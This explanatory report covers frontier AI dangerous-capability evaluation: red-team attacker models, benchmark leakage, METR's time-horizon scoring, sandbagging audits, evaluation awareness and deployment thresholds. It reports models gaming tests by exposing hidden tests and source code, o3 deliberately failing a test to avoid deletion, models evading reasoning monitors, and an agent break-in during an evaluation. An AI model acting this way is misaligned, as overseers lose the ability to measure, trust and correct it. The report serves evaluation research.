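For some time, evaluators have used models to write attacks. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, write prompts meant to get past its refusals on biology, violence and cyberattacks. GPT-Red also tests resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or document. Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%.

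OpenAI had also trained Astra against attacks of this kind, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity with the attacker's style. For the refusal test, OpenAI therefore took half the prompts from a held-out attacker, whose prompts had not been used in training. This serves the same purpose as a private set of questions, although two attackers built by the same company may produce similar prompts. Gray Swan also collects attacks from people, and has run 19 public competitions since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations.

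Models can also carry out elicitation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether leading models had memorised the answers to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

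The method worked on all three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the original fix for one task, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI doesn't report how much each model had memorised overall, so the examples are good evidence that answers leaked but don't show how much the leak raised each score.

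PostTrainBench Lite goes a step further and has an agent do the fine-tuning. The agent gets a small model that has only been through pretraining, one H100 chip, internet access and five hours to make the model better at a task such as mathematics or programming. It has to choose the data and the training method. Its result is

(*S*ₜᵣᵢₐₗ − *S*_base) / (*S*_instruct − *S*_base),

limited to values between 0 and 1. The three scores are those of the model the agent has trained, the original model, and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. If the original scored 20% and the fine-tuned version 60%, an agent that reached 50% would get 0.75. A judge model gives zero to any agent it catches training on the test questions.

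OpenAI uses this benchmark to measure whether models can do AI research, but an agent that did well could presumably also help evaluators use training to elicit a model's abilities. There is still little evidence for this. The benchmark uses models with at most four billion parameters and ordinary tasks with clear answers. An agent that can improve a small model's arithmetic might fail to elicit a frontier model's hidden knowledge of virology.

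There is even less evidence about how well models write tests of dangerous capabilities. Attack prompts are relatively easy to validate, because an evaluator can see whether the target model complied. A new virology task is harder to validate, because its answer key could be wrong or it could test something that doesn't matter to an attacker. A thousand tasks from one model could all share the same mistake. A convincing study would compare model-written tasks with expert-written ones and check which better predicted results in a laboratory or a simulated network. None of the projects above made that comparison.

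### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

OpenAI had good reason to investigate SWE-bench Verified. It had helped create the benchmark in 2024, and its Preparedness Framework includes tracking models' ability to do software engineering on their own. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so either the models were reaching their limits or something was wrong with the remaining tasks.

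Each task comes from a real bug report for an open-source program. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix. The benchmark then runs hidden tests, some to check that the bug is gone and others to check that everything else still works. OpenAI's software engineers had already reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three people checking each, to select the 500.

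For the new audit, OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | They demand one particular way of writing the fix, so other correct fixes fail |
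| Tests too wide | 18.8% | They check for features that the bug report never mentioned |
| Other | 5.1% | Various |

In one task, the hidden tests checked for a function called "get_annotation". The bug report didn't mention that name, and a programmer could fix the bug without using it.

OpenAI chose tasks that models found hard, which are more likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks already make up 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time. Much of the slowdown could therefore have come from faults in the benchmark.

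Leaked answers make this worse. A model that remembers the original fix can pass even a faulty test, because it knows the detail that the bug report left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the model mentioned in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced a certain option, and the hidden tests required that option. At this level, a higher score may reflect memory more than programming skill.

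OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same search found fewer and less serious leaks. Many dangerous-capability tests have been checked far less and may have similar flaws. OpenAI later found that one of its tests of AI research ability also contained problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. Evaluators should confirm that a task can be solved before concluding that a model can't do it.

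### Saturation and the recent-vulnerabilities test

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, so the test can't show whether more reasoning would help the model. Because of saturation, OpenAI has also retired the two tests it used to decide whether a model had reached its High cyber threshold.

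A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a threshold below the maximum. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench leaves little doubt that it is good at exploiting known flaws in Chrome's V8 component. But recall of published flaws may have contributed to the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take over the program.

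OpenAI therefore built a second version from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. These were disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so Astra could not have learned the flaws or their exploits from older training data. According to OpenAI, the second version contains 20 serious flaws in V8, from 13 releases of Chrome.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (older flaws) | 100% | 78.5% |
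| June–August 2026 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |

Both scores are much lower on the new flaws, but leaked answers aren't the only possible reason. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and combines five attempts, while the newer test measures full control of the program. The new flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI says some may not allow full control, so the highest possible score could be below 100%.

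Saturation on the older flaws had hidden most of Astra's lead over Sol. Astra's score was less than 1.3 times Sol's on those flaws, but at least 3.4 times Sol's on the new ones, using Sol's better result. Sol's lower result, an automatic score of 5.5%, was partly caused by the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, so an evaluator who relied on it would have underestimated Sol.

Twenty flaws are still a small sample. If each were a single independent trial, eight successes would give a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. Astra also discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in its attacks, which is stronger evidence because it can't have memorised them. The test was not designed to measure such discoveries, and a grader that accepted only the intended flaw could have marked the attempts as failures.

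The defence also works only for a time, because a model trained in 2027 may have been trained on descriptions of all 20 flaws, and the evaluator will then need new ones. An agent with internet access can look them up even now. Evaluators can instead write the test material privately. SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, uses 19 programs that its designers wrote for the benchmark. This prevents most leaks but not saturation, and Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts.

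### Cheating and METR's time horizon

METR measures how capable models are at software work by their time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. Length here means how long a person needs for the task, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

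The calculation fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

*p* = σ(*β*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)),

where *H* is the time horizon and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of eight hours and *β* = 0.7, the model would have an 89% chance on a one-hour task and an 11% chance on a 64-hour one.

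In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in this way and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. On one task, the model exposed the secret tests by hiding code in its trial submissions. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

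The table's second column gives an invented example for tasks of one length. In ten attempts, the model passes three times without cheating, fails four times and passes three times by cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
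| Drop the run | 3 of 7, or 43% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 6 of 10, or 60% | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

In the example, counting cheating as success raises the success rate above 50%, so the estimated horizon becomes longer than the task. How cheating is counted matters most for the longest tasks, because they determine where the curve falls to 50%. The estimate of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, is far longer than any task in the set. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

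Scoring a cheating attempt as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong because a model might take a shortcut on a task it could easily do. Counting it as a success assumes that the model could have solved the task, and so gives the same credit for finding a flaw in the test as for completing a day of programming.

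Dropping the runs in which the model cheated is neutral only if it cheats equally often whether or not it can do the task. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its capability. Dropping the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Rescoring the existing runs can't show which of these assumptions is right, because the transcripts don't show how the model would have done without cheating. METR would need to close the loopholes in the tasks and run them again. It might also need to change the instructions, since it believes their wording affects how often models cheat. It would then have to retest older models too, to keep the comparison fair.

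How to score cheating also depends on the threat. Counting a faked result as a failure makes sense if the concern is that a model will carry out AI research on its own, because a faked result is not research. But if the concern is cyberattacks, breaking into the hidden parts of a test is evidence of a relevant skill, which a score of zero would conceal. An evaluator can use one rule for every model, as METR normally does, but should report how often the rule applied and how much the result would change under the other rules.

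METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This conclusion is plausible, but it is less independent than a direct measurement would have been because some of the evidence came from the developer. The long-term trend also can't rule out a sudden jump in capabilities.

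## Checking whether a low score is real

A model may score badly on a dangerous-capability test because it lacks the capability or because something is holding it back. An evaluator who suspects the latter can try to remove the underperformance, so that the score reflects what the model can do. The evaluator can also try to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A method that is good at removing underperformance can still be bad at detecting sandbagging.

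Suppose an evaluator trains two models on a few correct answers and tests them again. One goes from 55% to 70% because it had been sandbagging. The other goes from 60% to 70% because it had misunderstood the answer format. Training has removed the underperformance in both models, so 70% is a better estimate of their capability than their original scores. But the evaluator couldn't tell from gains of 15 and 10 points which model had been sandbagging. A method can remove underperformance just by raising scores that are too low, but to detect sandbagging it must also leave honest models' scores roughly unchanged.

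A developer that has removed the underperformance on one test still has reasons to find out why it happened. If the model was sandbagging, it may also sandbag on tests where nobody can write correct answers to train it on, and its good behaviour in other safety tests would be harder to trust.

### The auditing game

In December 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which tested behavioural, interpretability and training methods on the same five models. A red team prepared the models. A blue team of three or four people, who didn't know how the red team had made them, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

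Two of the five models were password-locked, so the red team could prove that they were underperforming. Each had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one task. The other three were benign and could score no more than five points below the models the red team had made them from. The red team built the set to be hard to classify and gave some of the models harmless quirks. The tasks covered reasoning, programming, science questions, capture-the-flag challenges and tic-tac-toe.

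In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To classify a model correctly, the team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to a sandbagger and at most 50% to a benign model.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
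|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% (correct) |
| Oak | Sandbagger on capture-the-flag only | 93% (correct) | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% (correct) |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed. The team probably exaggerated its probabilities because the rules rewarded confident answers, but it would also have lost with less extreme probabilities.

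The red team's efforts account for much of this failure. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models and flagged none of the three benign ones.

### How transcripts, prompts and probes performed

The blue team based most of its first-phase judgements on prompting. It ran each model with many different instructions and looked for surprising jumps in its score. Some of the prompts, such as Bible verses, should not have helped an honest model. But unrelated prompts often raised benign models' scores at least as much as the sandbaggers'. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. The team also had a small model that it knew to be honest, but comparing other models with it helped little, because different benign models responded to different prompts. Prompting succeeded once, when an eight-point gain on capture-the-flag made the team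 rightly suspicious of Oak.

The team also read transcripts by hand and with AI tools. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, but it found many suspicious signs in the benign models. One AI tool flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on science questions as a possible sign that the model was aiming for a middling score. Yew was a copy of the small honest model, padded to look bigger. The team grew suspicious when Yew kept repeating failed commands, because it expected better from a model of that apparent size. Evaluators who overestimate how good a model should be can mistake weakness for sandbagging.

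Probes trained to recognise deception were arguably the best method in the first phase. Only Cedar's scores were clearly higher across many tasks. But the probes also reacted to the harmless quirks of Baobab and Oak. They raised a false alarm on Maple when the researchers compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when they later used a larger and more varied set. The team checked the probe on Oak by telling the model to sandbag, and rightly ignored the probe when its score did not rise.

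The team was so unsure of its probes that it also disregarded the correct signal on Cedar. Before receiving a model, evaluators can reduce this problem by collecting a varied comparison set and measuring how often the probe raises a false alarm on models they know to be honest.

### How training performed

For each model and task it had time for, the blue team trained the model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving the task, then kept the version that scored best. Cedar's scores rose sharply, with larger gains on the tasks where it had been underperforming more, so the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger.

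The team ran out of time to train any model on capture-the-flag during the game. When it did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. One correct demonstration of the right task therefore restored full performance in both sandbaggers, although only Cedar's recovery happened under blinded conditions. However, the size of Oak's gain would have been misleading. The password raises Oak's score by only 13 points, so the training did much more than remove the sandbagging.

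Benign models also improved. Baobab gained ten points on science questions, and the small honest model gained ten on one set of reasoning tasks. A model can underperform without sandbagging, for instance if it has never seen a good example of the task or if the red team's training slightly damaged it. Keeping the best of several trained versions can also inflate the score through luck. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by memorising the moves in the demonstration, and most models then scored almost 100%.

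The blue team hoped that demonstrations of other tasks would separate sandbagging models from honest ones. If one demonstration stopped a model from sandbagging, its scores might rise on every task, while an honest model might improve only on the task demonstrated. Cedar followed the sandbagging pattern, as one science demonstration raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. But the small honest model gained as much on reasoning from a programming demonstration as from a reasoning one, so improvement on other tasks was not a reliable sign of sandbagging.

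Training Oak on demonstrations of other tasks did not improve its capture-the-flag performance. Oak wasn't sandbagging on the other tasks, so the training had no sandbagging to correct. This kind of selective sandbagging is the most worrying case for dangerous-capability evaluators, because a model with a reason to hide something would need to underperform on only a few tasks. Training the models to stop refusing cut refusals almost to zero, but scores on most tasks got worse.

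UK AISI counts ten detection methods in the project, including some that the researchers tried only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. Adding noise to the weights multiplied the score by 1.09 on average where a model was sandbagging and by 1.04 where it wasn't, a difference too small to rely on. Sparse autoencoders found suggestive patterns in Cedar and Oak. But in the original, honest version of Llama, the most active pattern during the tests was associated with refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. A blinded team could have mistaken this for sandbagging.

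The researchers recommend that developers train a model on the task they are testing, to remove any sandbagging, and continue to work on detection. Such training is sensible where correct demonstrations exist, but they may not exist for open-ended research tasks.

The game can't be used to estimate a success rate for any method, since it involved only ten models, including those in the trial game, and one blue team. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the tasks had clear right answers. A password lock may also be easier to undo than real sandbagging. On the other hand, a model that was really sandbagging might have to work out when and how to underperform, and could reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas the red team trained its models to underperform without such reasoning.

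### Evaluation awareness

A password-locked model underperforms when the password is missing. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons would need another cue, and the obvious one is that it is being tested. Recognising this is called evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model may underperform when it recognises a test of biological or cyber skills, because a high score could lead to closer scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use.

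Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a model's score, and the model might even try harder. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two relevant studies. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. Knecht and colleagues found that a reasoning model's behaviour changes little when it states that it has recognised a test. Evaluators therefore need to measure whether a model recognises tests and, separately, whether this changes its results.

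| What to measure | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to recognise tests | Show the model records of tests and of ordinary use, and ask which are tests | The result depends on the choice of records and the wording of the question |
| Stated awareness | Search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested | The model may recognise a test without writing it down |
| Internal awareness | Train a probe to separate activations during tests from those during ordinary use | The probe may pick up some other difference between the two |
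| Effect on results | Suppress the internal signal by steering, then repeat the test | Steering may change other behaviour too |

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built *EvalDetectBench* to measure how well models recognise tests, using transcripts of evaluations from recent system cards and of ordinary use from various sources. They found two biases in earlier work. The choice of model used to write the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in results, enough to change which models ranked highest. In addition, a question chosen because it worked well on one model could perform little better than chance on another. A low score may therefore mean only that the evaluator asked in the wrong way.

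Measuring stated awareness is easier but can miss most cases in which a model recognises a test. O'Brien cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. If both measurements covered the same interactions, Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in at most about 3% of the tests it recognised, compared with about 15% for the earlier model. An evaluator who only read what the models wrote would have concluded that awareness had fallen. A model may be able to identify a test when asked without having thought about it during the task, so the gap doesn't prove concealment.

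Probes can find awareness that a model doesn't state. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo from successive stages of training. Evaluation awareness was already present after pretraining. It grew during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same, while the effects of steering became stronger at every stage. A probe could therefore give similar readings for two versions of a model even though the signal affects one much more.

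To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, evaluators have to change that awareness and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The company found internal representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" that became active when the model read staged emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Suppressing these representations made the model much less likely to say that it was being tested and, in some cases, more likely to misbehave. Even with them suppressed, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

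That experiment measured propensity. In a capability test, the evaluator would compare scores with and without steering. A higher score with steering would suggest that awareness had been lowering it. If the score stayed the same, either awareness had not affected it or the steering had failed to suppress the awareness. Steering equally hard in a random direction would show whether the effect depended on the direction chosen. There is some evidence that the approach can work when researchers already know how the model behaves outside tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then used steering to make it behave as it did with real users.

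### What developers have reported

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, distinguishes thinking about a test from gaming it. In verbalized metagaming, the model reasons explicitly about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. In oversight gaming, it also acts on this reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful. OpenAI added the distinction in a revision six days after publication. Only oversight gaming would make a score invalid, so evaluators should report the two rates separately. In another evaluation of the same model, Apollo Research found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast.

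GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to an OpenAI statement that thezvi quotes. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, we should assume future Astra models always know when they are being tested. This assumption is prudent for planning tests, but an increase in signs of awareness from one model to the next isn't enough to show that it's true.

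Changes in stated awareness are also becoming harder to interpret, because models can increasingly control what they write in their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when that reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long. Earlier models managed this much less often: GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. In some simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, Astra used its tools without writing any reasoning.

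Developers also search for sandbagging directly, as Anthropic did in its automated check of 1,000 Claude Opus 4.6 transcripts. If a check of this size found no cases, the 95% upper limit on the share of transcripts containing sandbagging would be about 0.3% if the grader could detect every case, and about 0.9% if it could detect only a third of them. If the sandbagging looked exactly like ordinary weakness, as Cedar's did to the blue team, finding no cases would set no upper limit. Such a check is useful for finding careless sandbagging and hidden refusals. To measure how much more it can find, a developer would have to mix in transcripts from a password-locked model and count how many the grader detects.

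*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### Do deployed models sandbag?

Recent models have most of the abilities that sandbagging requires. They can often recognise tests, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cites experiments in which models lowered their performance to roughly match that of weaker systems. In December 2025, its researchers still thought that models without special training would probably leave signs if they sandbagged. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected.

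But OpenAI obtained that result by pushing the model to evade its monitors. According to its system card, the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade. Such tests show how well monitoring would work against a model that tried to sandbag, but not how often a model would try.

In other experiments, researchers gave the model a reason to underperform without telling it to. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail. Nobody had instructed it to preserve itself, so this is better evidence of a propensity to sandbag than an experiment that tells the model to underperform. However, the researchers had planted the note, which made the consequence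 of a high score unusually clear.

None of these findings is a confirmed case of a deployed model spontaneously hiding a dangerous ability in a real evaluation. The nearest candidate is GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed results in biology. thezvi attributes them to sandbagging, but differences between the evaluators' tasks could also explain them. OpenAI could test which explanation is right by training the model on correct answers to the tests with disappointing scores, or by disguising those tests as ordinary work.

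The lack of a confirmed case of sandbagging is only moderately reassuring, because the auditing game showed that a capable team can miss a sandbagging model. Models trained on human text can underperform for many ordinary reasons, which are still the more likely explanation for most low scores. Training on the task can correct both deliberate and ordinary underperformance, so an evaluator can get a better estimate of capability without knowing which one caused the low score.

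### What to check, and in what order

The following order starts with cheap checks that need little access and leaves the most demanding ones until later.

1. Rule out ordinary faults. Repeat the test, and check for refusals, broken tools, tight limits and tasks that nobody could solve.
2. Compare the score with a prediction made before the test. Base the prediction on earlier models and on harmless tasks that need similar skills. A model that writes excellent software but fails simple exploit tasks deserves more suspicion than one that is weak at both. The prediction may also be wrong, as the blue team's was for Yew.
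3. Read the transcripts and any written reasoning. An explicit plan to fail is strong evidence of sandbagging. Finding nothing is weak evidence against it.
4. Make the test harder to recognise. Rewrite some tasks to look like ordinary work, keep the difficulty the same, and check whether the model recognises the new version less often. If its score rises as well, awareness may have been lowering it.
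5. Train the model on correct demonstrations of the same kind of task, then test it on tasks it hasn't seen. Give an honest model of similar ability the same training, to see how much improvement is normal.
6. Look inside the model for the cause. Use probes that have passed their controls, and steer against test recognition. If honest and sandbagged answers to similar questions are available, try reference-grafting. Treat any rise in the score as a better estimate of capability, even if the cause remains unclear.
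7. Record the highest score that leaked answers, cheating or newly taught skills do not explain. Report the evidence about sandbagging separately, and repeat the other dangerous-capability tests if that evidence is strong.

Evaluators should set aside time for step 5. In the auditing game, the blue team had 80 hours for training, or 16 per model, and ran out of time before trying the one demonstration that would have exposed Oak. Evaluators can save time by writing the demonstrations before receiving the model.

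Many outside evaluators can't complete every step. O'Brien notes that groups such as Apollo Research, METR and CAISI lack the time and access to test frontier models rigorously. Evaluators with only black-box access can complete the first four steps, though often without seeing the model's full reasoning. Their report should present the low score as a lower bound on the model's capability and state that nobody has tested whether training would raise it.

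## From results to a deployment decision

Once evaluators trust their scores, someone has to judge whether the evidence puts the model above a capability threshold. That judgement determines which safeguards the model needs.

### The decision rule

OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached a High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The stricter rule makes sense because a very capable model can do damage before release, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation.

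OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to the company, the group then assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar rule for models that reach one of its thresholds. The company prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept it before general release. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also compares models with thresholds to decide what protection they need.

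These frameworks leave a lot of room for judgement. OpenAI calls the pass marks on its tests "indicative thresholds", and a model can be above some and below others. The company weighs these results together with outside tests and expert opinion.

### Reached, not reached and cannot rule out

| Finding | What the evidence has to show | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | The model has done the dangerous task, or something close enough to it | Apply the safeguards for that level |
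| Not reached | The model would fail even with the help an attacker could realistically give it | Keep the safeguards for the level below, and test again when the model or the available tools improve |
| Cannot rule out | The model does well enough that the case for "not reached" no longer holds | Treat the threshold as reached while gathering better evidence |

"Not reached" is the hardest of these findings to support. It relies on the argument from inability, that a model is safe because it can't do the harm. Clymer and colleagues set four requirements for this argument. If a developer is 95% confident that each requirement holds, and the four are independent, it can be only about 81% confident that all of them hold.

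A developer can stop arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability and still release it, if it can show that the safeguards will hold. It can also treat a model as having reached a threshold as a precaution, without proving that it has. This is usually the better choice when the evidence is mixed, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than missing ones. But they still do some harm, including blocking legitimate research, so a developer can't sensibly treat every model as Critical.

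### gpt-oss

The release of gpt-oss in August 2025 depended on an argument from inability, because OpenAI could not filter or monitor a model that people ran on their own computers. The company cited its fine-tuning study, which compared gpt-oss with o3 and other open models, and METR's review of the study's method.

The published case did not include a trial with people or any evidence from the model's internals. The missing trial was the more serious gap, because OpenAI had to infer from written tests how much the model would help novices.

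### GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability

OpenAI first had to decide whether the argument from inability still held for GPT-6 Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations.

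OpenAI responded to the finding immediately by pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it could take actions, including in training and evaluation. It also strengthened protection of the weights and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. Being unable to rule out Critical capability therefore led OpenAI to apply many of the controls that a Critical finding would have required.

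On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical. A model can reach that threshold by finding unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical systems and developing working exploits without human help.

The benchmark scores gave limited support for this, because even the newer test mainly used known flaws. The strongest evidence came from the expert-led tests on real software described in OpenAI's system card.

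Experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it use the web and up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised Astra for safety and checked its results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Research with AI usually includes that kind of help, but if the experts had given it here, a success might have reflected their skill instead of Astra's.

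On one target, a widely used browser, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and combine them into an attack that escaped the browser's protected area. The experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the normal defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. On the second target, an operating system with strengthened defences, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

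These results are strong evidence that Astra can attack some well-protected software without guidance. Concluding that it can attack "many" critical systems takes some extrapolation, because the two expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. In broader tests on real software and hardware by the outside company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

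The two sets of results may differ because the testers used different targets, set-ups or definitions of "hardened". OpenAI withheld the product names and technical details because the flaws might still be unpatched, so outsiders can't yet tell why the results differ. Given the uncertainty, OpenAI was right to designate the model Critical, because two confirmed successes on real products count for more than failures on other targets.

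The case for the designation included no evidence from fine-tuning on attack tasks or from interpretability. This was a minor weakness, because both methods mainly help find abilities that ordinary tests miss, and ordinary tests had already found this one.

OpenAI released Astra two days later but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities. It first gave a small group of testers access to them and planned a wider programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue. The default version refused tasks that called for those abilities. The benchmark results in *Path to Astra* came from a version with Daybreak Blue access, so they do not measure what an ordinary user could get from the model.

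### GPT-6 Astra's other two findings

OpenAI also assessed Astra in biology and chemistry, but the evidence was much less direct. For the High threshold, it used four sets of questions about laboratory problems and compared the model's scores with those of experts. The last column below counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on the score.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Refusals counted as correct |
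|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scored above the threshold on three tests, but its result on the tacit-knowledge test depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. The scores on that test correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. To reach 80%, Astra would have needed to answer ten of the 16 refused questions correctly. It quite likely would have, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, unless the refused questions were much harder.

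OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, and said that laboratory trials with people might eventually change this conclusion. In the card's summary, OpenAI says only that the model reaches High. Readers who see only the summary could wrongly think that Astra had demonstrated that level of capability.

To place Astra below the Critical threshold, OpenAI had to argue that the model could neither help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat nor complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI tested whether Astra could predict the results of mostly unpublished laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses. Astra and a helpful-only version scored below the threshold on all four tests. The closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, on a test of predicting which altered virus shells would form properly.

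This argument from inability has several weak points. Predicting experimental results is only one part of designing a pathogen. The thresholds for the three newest tests came partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and the company said the thresholds were difficult to set. It named prompting and scaffolding as its elicitation methods, and acknowledged that fine-tuning or longer runs might reveal more capability.

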